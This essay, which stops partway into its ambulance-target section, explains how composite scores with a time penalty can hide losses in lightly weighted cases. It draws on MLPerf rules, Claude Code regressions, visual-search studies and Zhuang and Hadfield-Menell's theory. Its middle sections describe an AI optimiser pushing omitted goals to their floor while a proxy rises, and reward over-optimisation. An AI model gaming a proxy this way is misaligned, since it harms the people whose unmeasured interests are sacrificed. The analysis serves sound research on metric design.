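# How optimising a composite score under speed pressure can harm the cases it weights lightly

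## What a composite score measures and what it can hide

A composite score is a single number that combines several measurements. University and hospital league tables use such scores, as do many engineering decisions. A team choosing between two versions of an AI model may add up how often each version answers correctly on many kinds of question, then subtract a penalty for the time it takes. The total makes the choice easy, but it can rise while the system gets worse at some tasks, because gains elsewhere can outweigh a large drop in a part that counts for little.

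The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for people who build country rankings, says composite scores make complicated matters easier to read. It also warns that they "may disguise serious failings in some dimensions" if their construction is not transparent. Transparency helps, but a score can hide such failings even when everybody can read its formula.

### The arithmetic of an average

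A region is a set of cases that belong together, such as a language, a patient group, a class of inputs or a level of difficulty. In its simplest form a composite score over *k* regions, with a charge for time, is

S = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₖqₖ − λT

where each q is the quality of the system's work in one region, each w is the weight on that region, and T is the average time per case. The symbol λ stands for the price of time: the number of score points that the formula charges for one unit of time or length.

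OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about healthcare. Suppose that a test scores a chatbot by its percentage of good answers, and that exactly 5% of the questions are about health. If a new version does 10 percentage points worse on the health questions, its overall score falls by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. A gain of 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53 points, on the other 95% of questions would cancel that drop, and any larger gain would give the new version a higher overall score than the old one. On a test of 1,000 questions, the two versions would tie if the new one gave five fewer good answers on health and five more on other topics.

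If a region holds a share *p* of the cases and quality there falls by *d* points, a gain of *pd*/(1 − *p*) points everywhere else hides the fall in the composite score. The gain needed shrinks almost in proportion to the region's share.

| Share of cases in the region | Effect of a 10-point fall on the average | Gain elsewhere that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 5% | −0.5 points | 0.53 points |
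| 1% | −0.1 points | 0.10 points |
| 0.1% | −0.01 points | 0.01 points |

If the score includes a time penalty, faster answers can also offset the loss. When λ is one point per second, saving half a second per case makes up for the 10-point fall in health answers, even though no answers have improved.

A region can also contain other, very small regions. OpenAI counted about 580,000 health messages a week from American "hospital deserts", places more than a 30-minute drive from a general hospital. People worldwide send billions of health messages a week. If every answer sent to those places went from right to wrong, average accuracy across all health messages would drop by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

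Averages do this by design. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) points out that the ratio of two weights in a weighted sum is a rate of substitution, which sets how much one variable must rise to offset a one-unit fall in the other. The weights in the health example are 1 to 19, so a 10-point fall in the lightly weighted variable is offset by a rise of 10/19, or 0.53 points, in the other. People who set weights usually think of them as statements of importance. The OECD handbook notes that this is inconsistent with how weights work in a sum, where they determine how much of a surplus in one variable makes up for a deficit in another.

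### Effective weight

The effective weight of a region is how much the composite score changes when quality in that region changes by one unit (the partial derivative of S with respect to that region's q). For the simple sum above, the effective weight is w. Real scores are seldom that simple, and several common steps in building one make the effective weight differ from w.

Grouping is one such step. The OECD handbook notes that weighting individual variables equally favours whichever dimension has more of them. A score that averages three measures of speed with one of accuracy puts three quarters of its weight on speed, even though all four measures are weighted equally. Rescaling has a similar effect. Many index builders rescale each variable so that the worst competitor gets 0 and the best gets 1. One point of accuracy is then worth half the scale if the competitors' accuracy scores span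 two points, but only a fiftieth if they span 50.

An indicator's influence on a composite score also depends on its variance and its correlation with the other indicators. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, and takes the plain average because the three should count equally. If the three scores are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications account for seven-ninths of the variance in the index. Even if the scores are rescaled to equal variance, a correlation of 0.7 between teaching and administration makes the index follow teaching about three times as closely as publications, measured by squared correlation. Paruolo and colleagues also examined six real indices, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university league tables,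 and found that stated weights hardly ever matched actual influence. Often, no set of non-negative weights could have produced the importance the builders had announced. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) proposes a method for keeping each indicator's contribution to the variance at the level the builders intended.

Since the late 1960s, psychometricians have used "effective weight" to mean the share of a composite's variance associated with one component. It helps readers of rankings see which measurement separates high scorers from low scorers. Someone trying to raise a score needs to know the rate of change instead, which is how much the score rises with one more point of quality in a given region.

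### Weights that nobody chose

In the dean's case, someone chose the three weights, but very often nobody does. When a team reports "accuracy", the percentage of test items its system gets right, each region's weight is its share of the items. That share may reflect only which questions were easy to collect. The OECD handbook notes, in its own field, that equal weighting does not mean the absence of weights.

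A company that monitors its live service, by average user rating for instance, weights each region by its share of the traffic. This is arguably fairer, since every request counts once, but it doesn't account for how much a wrong answer could harm the person asking. For example, a question about whether sudden loss of vision is an emergency counts as much as a request for a limerick.

Training data also sets weights, at an earlier stage. Developers commonly train a model to reduce its average error over the training examples. If one example in a thousand is in Welsh, and errors in Welsh are about as large as errors elsewhere, then Welsh contributes about a thousandth of that average. A subject can make up 5% of a system's traffic, 1% of its test items and even less of its training data, and different people will have set each figure for their own reasons.

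A score that counts only how many cases reach a pass mark has the most abrupt weights, because improvement raises the score only when it carries a case across the mark. American school accountability has worked this way, by counting the pupils who reach a standard called proficiency. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, studied Chicago's public schools after two such reforms, a district programme of 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind Act, which reached the schools in 2002. Reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the least academically advantaged. A pupil far below the mark can learn a great deal in a year and still add nothing to the count. The next section uses an allocation model to examine how such a rule affects the way teachers divide their time.

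The computer industry uses pass marks in its speed contests. The best known is MLPerf, run by the consortium MLCommons. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* describes datacentre tests in which a system must typically keep 99% or 99.9% of a reference model's accuracy, and the published result is then its speed. Accuracy above the mark doesn't improve the result. The rule limits the total loss of accuracy but not which cases it falls on. For the image classifier ResNet-50, the reference accuracy is 76.46% on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the mark is 99% of that. A system that lost every correct answer in ten average classes, and none in the other 990, would still pass. There is no sign that any entrant's system has done this.

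### Why a charge for time matters

A composite score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of what they want. Goodhart's law says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, for his 1975 remarks on British monetary policy. Average accuracy, for example, may be a good guide to quality in every region only until people start optimising it. The theory of why and when this happens comes later.

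Speed pressure is any reward for using less time, computation or text. It deserves separate treatment from other terms in a score because time can be measured on every case, without a correct answer for comparison or an expert to judge. Measuring quality requires both, and there are few cases to judge in a rare region.

Suppose that accuracy on health questions truly falls from 80% to 70%, and that testers measure the old and new versions on separate samples of 50, the number of health questions in the 1,000-question test. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of chance fluctuations, is about 8.6 points, so the real fall of 10 points barely exceeds it. The time saved is easier to detect because it shows up on all 1,000 questions. A team that tries many small changes and keeps those that raise the score will therefore tend to keep the ones that save time, along with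 some accuracy losses that it mistook for noise.

For the 2026 round of MLPerf, MLCommons (2026) added a test built on GPT-OSS 120B, an open model that can reason at low, medium or high effort. To qualify, entrants must run the model at high effort and score at least 82.92% on competition mathematics, 74.95% on graduate-level science and 84.68% on coding. The speed test uses more routine work, summarising medical articles at low effort. Because the two sets of tasks differ, the organisers added two checks to stop entrants trading accuracy for speed in the fast runs. One repeats the accuracy test, but only on the science questions, since using all three sets would have taken too much computation. The other requires the average length of the summaries to stay within 10% of the reference. Neither check grades what the summaries contain, so the benchmark measures speed on one kind of work and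 accuracy on another.

Economists found the same imbalance when they studied pay. According to MIT Sloan's account of a lecture by Bengt Holmström, who won a Nobel prize for work on contracts, he observed that "quantity is easy to measure, quality is harder". If a teacher's salary depends on test scores, the teacher may spend too little time on skills such as creativity that no test measures well. Holmström advised weakening the incentive in such jobs. Some index builders do the opposite and give higher weights to the variables with the most reliable data. The OECD handbook warns that this favours whatever data is readily available. In a score that combines speed and quality, the practice would favour speed, because data on speed is easier to get.

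### Three situations

A region can get worse while the total improves without anyone having made a mistake. Three situations call for different responses, so it helps to name them.

An *endorsed trade-off* is one the designer would accept after seeing the loss region by region. Using less computation on simple requests and getting an occasional clumsy sentence is often an endorsed trade-off. In an *unwitting trade-off*, the loss enters the score, but with so little weight that a gain elsewhere covers it. The designer sees only the total and never learns of an exchange they would have refused. The 10-point fall in health answers is an example. An *unregistered loss* has an effective weight of zero in the score, because either no test item covers the affected cases or the items that do can't detect what went wrong.

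Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had a run of faults in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces several weeks of complaints to three changes, each intended to save time or text.

On March 4 the company lowered the assistant's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company knew about this trade-off, thought it worthwhile at the time, and explained its reasons to users. Users preferred high effort by default, with the option of choosing less for simple tasks, and on April 7 the company reversed what it now called "the wrong tradeoff". Knowing about the trade-off didn't guarantee a good decision, but users could see both what they gained and what they lost, so they could object and the company could change the default.

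The instruction released on April 16 told the model to keep text between its actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks, and none of the evaluations it ran got worse. Its engineers tried a broader set of evaluations only after the complaints, removing lines of the instructions one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on April 20. The loss had gone unregistered until the broader tests, and reweighting the original evaluations would not have exposed it, because none of their scores had dropped.

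The remaining change, made on March 26, was a programming error rather than a trade-off. The company meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so that they would resume faster. The faulty code cleared it again at every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by the company's own staff, partly because it affected only sessions resumed after going idle. Because each of the three changes affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, the complaints at first looked much like ordinary variation in user reports.

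The right response depends on which of these happened. Someone who objects to an endorsed trade-off has to argue that the gain wasn't worth the loss. An unwitting trade-off calls for a larger weight on the cases that got worse. A larger weight doesn't help with an unregistered loss, because there is no measurement to multiply until somebody builds one. In practice, the last two can overlap. A score may include fifty health questions, but if chance moves their result by 8 or 9 points from one test to the next, a fall of 10 may go unnoticed, just as it would without the questions.

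## How weights and the price of time decide which cases lose

A small model can show which cases lose when time gets more expensive. Suppose that quality in a region rises with the time *t* spent on each case, quickly at first and then more and more slowly:

q(t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

The constant τ measures how hard the region is. Quality reaches 63% at t = τ, 86% at 2τ and 95% at 3τ. A system that makes repeated attempts at a problem follows this curve if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, where t is the number of attempts and q is the chance that at least one succeeds. Each attempt has a 63% chance of success in an easy region with τ = 1 and a 22% chance in a hard one with τ = 4.

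Suppose 90% of cases are in the easy region and 10% are in the hard region, and the score weights the regions 0.9 and 0.1 to match. Quality runs from 0 to 1, so a time penalty of λ = 0.01 subtracts one percentage point from the score for each unit of average time.

### One time setting for every case

Many systems treat every case alike. They may have a fixed number of attempts, a word limit, or a default level of reasoning effort like the one Anthropic lowered in March 2026. With a single *t* for both regions, the composite score is

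S(t) = 0.9(1 − e^(−t)) + 0.1(1 − e^(−t/4)) − λt

The best setting is the one at which a little more time adds exactly as much weighted quality as it costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

0.9e^(−t) + 0.025e^(−t/4) = λ

At λ = 0.01 the solution is t = 5.50, where the two terms on the left are 0.0037 and 0.0063. Quality is 99.6% in the easy region and 74.7% in the hard one. At λ = 0.03 the solution is t = 3.79, where the terms are 0.0203 and 0.0097. Quality falls to 97.7% in the easy region and 61.2% in the hard one.

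Tripling the price of time cuts time by 31% and average quality by 3 points, from 97.1% to 94.1%. Quality falls by less than 2 points in the easy region and by 13.5 in the hard region. At the new price, the old setting scores 80.6 points in total and the new one scores 82.7, so someone who saw only the total would have no reason to object.

The hard region loses more because its quality is still rising with time when the easy region's has almost levelled off. At t = 5.50, quality is rising by 6.3 points per unit of time in the hard region and 0.4 points in the easy region. Even with a tenth of the weight, the hard region provides nearly two thirds of the weighted gain that justifies taking this long.

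The regions share a setting, and the larger one has more influence over it, so quality in the hard region depends on its share of the cases. The hard region makes up a tenth of the cases, and at λ = 0.01 its quality is 74.7%. That would be 92% if it made up half of the cases, and 68.9% if it made up a hundredth.

### Time set case by case

Now suppose that the system can choose a different time for each region. A region with a share *p* of the cases, and a weight equal to that share, adds p × q(t) to the score and costs p × λt. Both terms contain *p*, so it cancels when we look for the best time:

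(1/τ)e^(−t/τ) = λ, and therefore q = 1 − λτ

The share has dropped out. At the best setting, quality depends only on the price of time and the difficulty of the region.

| | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| **One shared time** | | |
| Quality, easy region | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| Quality, hard region | 74.7% | 61.2% |
| Average time | 5.50 | 3.79 |
| **Time set case by case** | | |
| Quality, easy region | 99.0% | 97.0% |
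| Quality, hard region | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Average time | 5.43 | 4.00 |

At the lower price, choosing a separate time for each region raises quality by 21 points in the hard region, lowers it by 0.6 points in the easy region and takes slightly less time overall. When the price triples, quality falls by 8 points in the hard region and by 2 in the easy one. The hard region loses four times as much only because its τ is four times as large. Quality in an equally hard region containing only one case in a thousand would also fall from 96% to 88%.

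Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply the same objective to language models. They maximise accuracy minus λ times the number of answers a model samples before taking a majority vote. They show that the problem splits into a separate choice for each question once λ is fixed, and that the average number of samples never rises as λ rises. A search over λ can therefore find a value that fits a given budget. This means a cap on average time works much like a price on time, even where no formula includes one.

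They then trained a small classifier to predict the best number of samples for a question from easily computed features, such as its length. They tested it on 200 competition mathematics problems of medium difficulty, using the model DeepSeek-V3. Allocating samples at random, with an average of three per question, gave 53.4% accuracy. The classifier reached 57.5% with slightly fewer samples. This was close to the 58.6% reached by an ideal allocation, which used each question's measured accuracy at every budget.

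To set time case by case, a system needs to tell the cases apart. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, studied how to divide repeated attempts among mathematics, coding and formal-proof problems when a checker confirms each success. On the hardest set, giving every unsolved problem an equal turn solved 14% of the problems, while a method that also used a related model's past results on the same problems solved 27%. Without such records, none of the methods Bae tested beat equal turns. A system that can't recognise its hard cases in advance is therefore in much the same position as one that uses a single time setting for every case.

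### Cases too hard to be worth any time

Some hard cases get no time even when time is set case by case. Quality, q = 1 − λτ, falls to zero at τ = 1/λ, and for any larger τ the best amount of time is zero. The cut-off is τ = 100 when the price of time, λ, is 0.01, and about 33 when it is 0.03. At λ = 0.01, a region with τ = 35 gets about 37 units of time per case, nearly the most that any region gets, and its quality is 65%. If the price rises to 0.03, the same region gets no time.

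Bae derives the same rule for repeated attempts and credits it to work by Koopman (1957) and Stone (1975) on allocating limited search effort. Under this rule, time per case rises with difficulty up to a point, then falls to zero. Bae found at least 13 papers on language models whose methods give more attempts to harder problems, with no exception for hopeless ones. The best published rule of this kind achieved at least half of the possible gain on problem sets that the model mostly solved, but at most 13% on hard sets, even when given the true success rates.

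Some training methods assume that additional reasoning helps a harder question at least as much as an easier one. *CODA* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses this assumption to motivate a length penalty that adapts to difficulty. In the model above, the assumption holds only after about 1.8 units of time. Before that, the easy region gains more from each extra moment. A hopeless region never gains enough to cover the price of time.

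Whether it is right to give up on these cases depends on what the score leaves out. If a case is hopeless for the system but not for a human expert, the best response may be to pass it to the expert, but the model doesn't include that option.

### Weights below traffic share

The cancellation needs a region's weight to equal its share of the cases on which the system spends time. If the weight is *w* and the share is *p*, the best quality becomes

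q = 1 − λτ(p/w)

If a region's weight is a fifth of its share of the traffic, its effective price of time is five times as high. This can easily happen when a team measures quality on a test set and time on the live service. For example, a subject might make up 5% of the traffic but only 1% of the test items. If it is as hard as the region with τ = 4, its quality is 80% at λ = 0.01 and 40% at λ = 0.03, compared with 96% and 88% if its weight matched its traffic, and at λ = 0.05 it gets no time.

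A team that measured quality and time on the test set would avoid this distortion, because the subject would make up 1% of both sums. It could also raise the subject's weight to 5%, or set a minimum standard for each region.

### Fixed costs

Some kinds of help take time on every case, including those that don't need it. A medical chatbot might check each message for signs of a rare emergency and send the matches to a more careful system. Let the check add *c* units of time to every message and raise quality in the rare region by *g*. Ignoring the time spent on the few matches, the check lowers the composite score, and an optimiser will drop it, when

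w × g < λ × c

Suppose the region has 3% of the weight, and the check takes half a unit of time and improves quality there by 30 points. The check then adds 0.03 × 30 = 0.9 points to average quality. At λ = 0.01, the time penalty is 0.5 points, so optimisation keeps the check. At λ = 0.03, the penalty is 1.5 points, so removing the check raises the composite score by 0.6 points, while the region loses all 30 points at once. If the region had 6% of the weight, optimisation would keep the check at either value of λ.

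Here a region's small size puts it at a disadvantage, because the added time is the same however few cases benefit. If regions have the same gain and need the same added time, a rising price of time removes help from the rarest ones first. If only the region's own cases took the extra time, its size would cancel out again. At λ = 0.03, a gain of 30 points would then justify up to ten units of time on each of those cases, however rare they were.

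### Pass marks

With the curves so far, any improvement raises the score. Under a pass mark, a teacher who wants to raise the score should divide the hours differently.

A teacher might have one pupil who has already reached the standard, another who needs 8 more hours of help, and a third who needs 40. The school's score adds 1 for each pupil who passes and subtracts 0.05 for each hour of help, because the teacher could use that hour elsewhere. Helping a pupil to pass therefore raises the score only if it takes less than 20 hours. A teacher who maximises the score gives 8 hours to the second pupil and none to the other two. If the score subtracts 0.15 per hour instead, the limit falls to about 7 hours, and the second pupil gets no help either.

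Chance in exams and uncertainty about how far each pupil is from the mark would make these limits less exact, but the pattern still fits what Neal and Schanzenbach found in Chicago. The pupil who needs 40 hours loses help because of the distance to the mark, not because such pupils are in a minority, and a class full of them would fare no better.

### Rare targets in human visual search

People who look for rare things also tend to miss them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search pictures somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. According to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Wolfe and colleagues proposed that each correct answer of "nothing here" encourages people to stop a little sooner, until they give up in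 less time than it takes on average to find a target.

This resembles the model with one shared time setting. Searchers can't know beforehand which pictures contain a target, so they have to use one stopping rule for all of them, and when targets are rare they spend most of their time on pictures without one. A person who cared only about speed and the share of correct answers could say "nothing" without looking and be right 99% of the time, but the volunteers searched far more carefully than that.

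People may carry a habit from one search to another. Son, Park and Hyun, in *Asia Pacific Conference on Vision 2016 Abstracts*, had participants alternate between two searches. They varied how often the target was present in one search and kept it at half the time in the other. Performance in the other search still changed, but only when the items in the two searches looked alike.

Fleck and Mitroff repeated the rare-target experiment in 2007, but let half of the participants press a key to correct their previous answer. Twenty young adults looked for tools among other objects. Those without the key missed 10% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, 19% when a tenth did and 31% when one in fifty did. Those with the key missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the rare target but had already pressed "no" out of habit. With only ten people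 in each group, the experiment could not rule out a smaller effect of rarity among those who had the key.

Some researchers doubted that the tendency to miss rare targets would matter much in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in a hospital in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, keeping the share of cases with cancer at about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Rarity was not the only difference between the settings, since the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should if anything have been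 higher in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real.

Early quitting is probably only part of the explanation. If it were the whole explanation, making people slow down should reduce the misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce them, including forcing slower responses. The only attempt that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, and it also increased false alarms.

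*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Feedback on whether each answer was right made the shift larger, perhaps because it kept reminding people how rare the targets were. The true shift may be smaller, since the largest effects came from small studies and fewer than half of the eligible results had usable data. A lower price of time would let people search for longer, but it wouldn't by itself change how much evidence they demand.

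Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another account in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of displays, and repeatedly asked whether their minds had been on the task. People again missed more targets when targets were rare, but in most of the analyses mind wandering alone explained the misses about as well as mind wandering and rarity together. They still think rarity has some direct effect, because the competing statistical models fitted almost equally well and two decades of earlier work suggest one. Mind wandering made correct "no target" answers slower, so it is hard to describe as a trade of accuracy for speed. To the extent that this account is right, the misses come more from boredom than from haste, and the comparison with a price of time is weaker.

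When people search for many kinds of target at once, they can also be more likely to miss the rare kinds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players also had less practice with the rarest items, which may explain some of the gap.

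Rewards can shift attention back towards rare targets, much as a larger weight would in a composite score. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger influence.

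## When the score leaves part of the goal out: theory and the eight-minute ambulance target

A composite score gives some weight to a lightly weighted region but none to anything its designers left out. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example of measuring a school half on reading and half on arithmetic, which leaves science, art and physical education with 0%. The staff may value art as much as ever, but every art lesson takes an hour they could spend teaching reading.

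Theorists have worked out when leaving part of a goal out of a score does harm. Records from English ambulance services, which worked under an eight-minute target in the early 2000s, allow a rough test of the theory.

### A proxy that mentions only part of the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a person who hands a task to a powerful robot. The person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Nobody can list everything they care about, so the person gives the robot a proxy that includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L.

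The attributes compete for limited resources. A constraint function C represents the total demand a state of the world places on those resources. Raising any attribute raises C, and only states with C at or below zero are possible. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot starts from the current state of the world and keeps improving the proxy for as long as it can.

They prove in Theorem 1 that if this process settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its floor. Suppose the robot has settled and one omitted attribute is still above its floor. The robot could lower that attribute slightly and use the shared resource this frees to raise an attribute the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so the robot can't have settled. The proof doesn't depend on how much the person values the omitted attribute, so the result holds even for the one they value most.

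Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this unsurprising and add that the final state may even be optimal. Suppose the score includes only one of two attributes, and one unit of either can always be exchanged for one unit of the other. If the person values the included attribute twice as much as the omitted one, they would want everything moved into it. If they value the two equally, the shift makes no difference to them.

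### A worked example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a content recommendation system to show how the shift can do harm. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The real value of a state is the sum of these four attributes. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, with quality and diversity in between. The designers build their proxy from revenue and quality alone.

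The system begins with plenty of diversity and well-being. Suppose that it has 7 units of each, along with 1 unit each of revenue and quality. This uses the whole allowance, since 49 + 49 + 1 + 1 = 100. If the optimiser raises revenue and quality in step, the system passes through these states:

| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
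| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Real value rises at first because revenue and quality start low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the real value gained per unit of resource spent on it. Because the constraint squares each attribute's level, sensitivity at level s is 1/(2s). It starts at 1/2 for revenue and 1/14 for diversity, so a very small cut in diversity allows a gain in revenue about seven times as large. This ratio shrinks as the exchange continues, and the sensitivities are equal when every attribute is at 5. Beyond that point, each further unit of revenue requires giving up more than a unit of diversity, but the proxy keeps rising. Designers who checked real value early would see it rising with the proxy and might reasonably conclude that the proxy was a good one.

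The effect of optimising also depends on the starting point. A system that began with 10 units of diversity and nothing else would have a real value of 10, and fully optimising the same proxy would raise it to 14.14.

Even a small weight on the missing attributes helps. Suppose the designers include diversity and well-being in the proxy at a tenth of the weight of revenue and quality. The best state for the proxy then has about 7.04 units each of revenue and quality and 0.70 each of the other two, and real value is 15.5, up from 14.1 when the proxy omits them. At half the weight, the levels are 6.3 and 3.2 and real value is 19.0. In this example, the final level of each attribute is proportional to its weight, so a lightly weighted attribute still loses most of what it had but doesn't fall to its minimum.

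### How bad the outcome can get

The loss in the example stops at 14.14 because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which real value falls without limit, whichever attributes the proxy includes.

The main condition is that, for every level u, the set of possible states with a real value of at least u is *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, moving the state far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than u. At least one attribute that the proxy leaves out must also be able to fall far enough to cause the damage before it reaches its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness is necessary as well as sufficient. Without it, they can construct a proxy that a robot could push to its limit while real value kept returning to an acceptable level.

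A worker who divides ten hours between two duties meets the condition if each duty's value is the natural logarithm of the hours it gets. With five hours each, the total value is 3.22. If a proxy mentions only the first duty, the worker might give it nine hours, and the total falls to 2.20. At 9.9 hours the total is about zero, and at 9.99 hours it is −2.30. Going from 9.9 to 9.99 hours adds less than 0.01 to the proxy but takes 2.3 from the value of the second duty, and nothing stops the worker from going further. A rule that the second duty must get at least one hour would keep the total from falling below 2.20.

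Trading one unit of one attribute for one unit of the other, when both are valued equally, fails the condition because one can rise and the other fall indefinitely without changing the total.

The theory predicts harm only if the measured and unmeasured parts of a goal compete for resources, and if the unmeasured parts can fall low enough for the loss to matter. If a school taught art with separate staff in separate hours, for example, a target for reading would take nothing from art. The theory also describes the result of optimising as far as possible, and most organisations stop well short of that.

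Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine stopping the robot from changing the unmentioned attributes and letting the person revise the proxy at regular intervals. In their model, combining these two remedies leads to the best possible state. The designers could start from the levels in the table, name only revenue and diversity, and keep the other attributes fixed, which would bring revenue and diversity to 5 each. They could then do the same with quality and well-being, for a total of 20. But they would have to measure well-being, which they left out because it was so hard to measure, and keeping a large and partly unknown set of attributes fixed is an unsolved problem.

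### Paying for the part that can be measured

Economists reached a similar result for employees thirty years earlier. In Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), a worker divides effort among several tasks, the employer has noisy measures of some of them, and pay is a fixed sum plus a rate for measured performance. If extra effort on one task makes effort on another more burdensome for the worker, raising the rate for the first leads the worker to put less effort into the second.

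Take again the teacher whose pay depends on a test, and suppose that the test measures basic skills but not reasoning. For a teacher who doesn't mind risk, Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best rate of pay on the test comes down to

a = B₁ − B₂d

Here B₁ is the value of one more unit of effort on basic skills, B₂ is the value of one more unit on reasoning, and d is the effort on reasoning that each extra unit on basic skills displaces. Suppose B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 1.5. If an extra hour on basic skills takes half an hour from reasoning, the best rate is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, a quarter of what it would be if nothing were displaced. If it takes forty minutes, the best rate is zero. When the two kinds of teaching support each other, d is negative and the best rate is higher than B₁.

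Their first proposition goes further. A homeowner who hires a builder can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy and attention to detail. If the builder neglects those entirely, the job is worth nothing to the homeowner. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and that the builder likes both parts of the job equally. On a fixed fee, the builder is therefore willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on punctuality pay better than an hour spent on care, so the builder spends all the hours on punctuality. The best contract therefore has no bonus at all, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

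The shift is complete only if the two uses of time are perfect substitutes for the builder. Real workers may enjoy careful work or take pride in it, and would then need a larger bonus to give it up.

Weaker incentives work in this model because people bring some motivation of their own. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot optimises only the proxy, so the nearest equivalent is to stop it early. Where tasks can be separated, Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest.

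### Which kind of Goodhart's law this is

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a proxy and a goal come apart.

- **Regressional:** Choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure also selects for the errors in the measure. The ambulance service with the best figures in a given year probably had some luck.
- **Extremal:** A relationship that holds under ordinary conditions fails when optimisation pushes the measure to values nobody had observed.
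- **Causal:** Somebody changes the measure in a way that doesn't carry through to the goal, as when a teacher alters test marks.
- **Adversarial:** People with aims of their own respond to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include here the "cobra effect", named after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe an omitted attribute as an "ignored additional cause", meaning that the goal depends on several things and the measure is related to only some of them. If the omitted attribute varies like random noise, the regressional effect is stronger and the real gain is smaller than the measure suggests. In the recommendation example, though, diversity and well-being fall steadily as the proxy rises, and real value turns down only after the proxy has moved far from its starting point. That fits the extremal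 variant. The same rise and fall occurs in reward over-optimisation, where optimising a learned reward too far makes the outcome worse. When a manager or employee optimises the measure in response to an incentive, the effect is also adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together.

Over-optimisation can also do harm without competition for resources. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat the gap between a measure and a goal as a random quantity. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, which describes how often very large gaps occur.

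### The eight-minute target

After a review in 1996, England's ambulance trusts, the public bodies that ran the service in each area, had to sort emergency calls into three categories. Category A calls might be immediately life-threatening, category B calls were serious but not immediately life-threatening, and category C calls were neither. Trusts had to reach 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes by March 2001. Urban trusts had to reach 95% of category B and C calls within 14 minutes, and rural trusts had to do so within 19 minutes.

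The medical case for speed rested on cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) cites Scottish research in which only 6% of cardiac arrest patients reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that reaching them within 8 or 5 minutes would have raised survival to between 8% and 10%.

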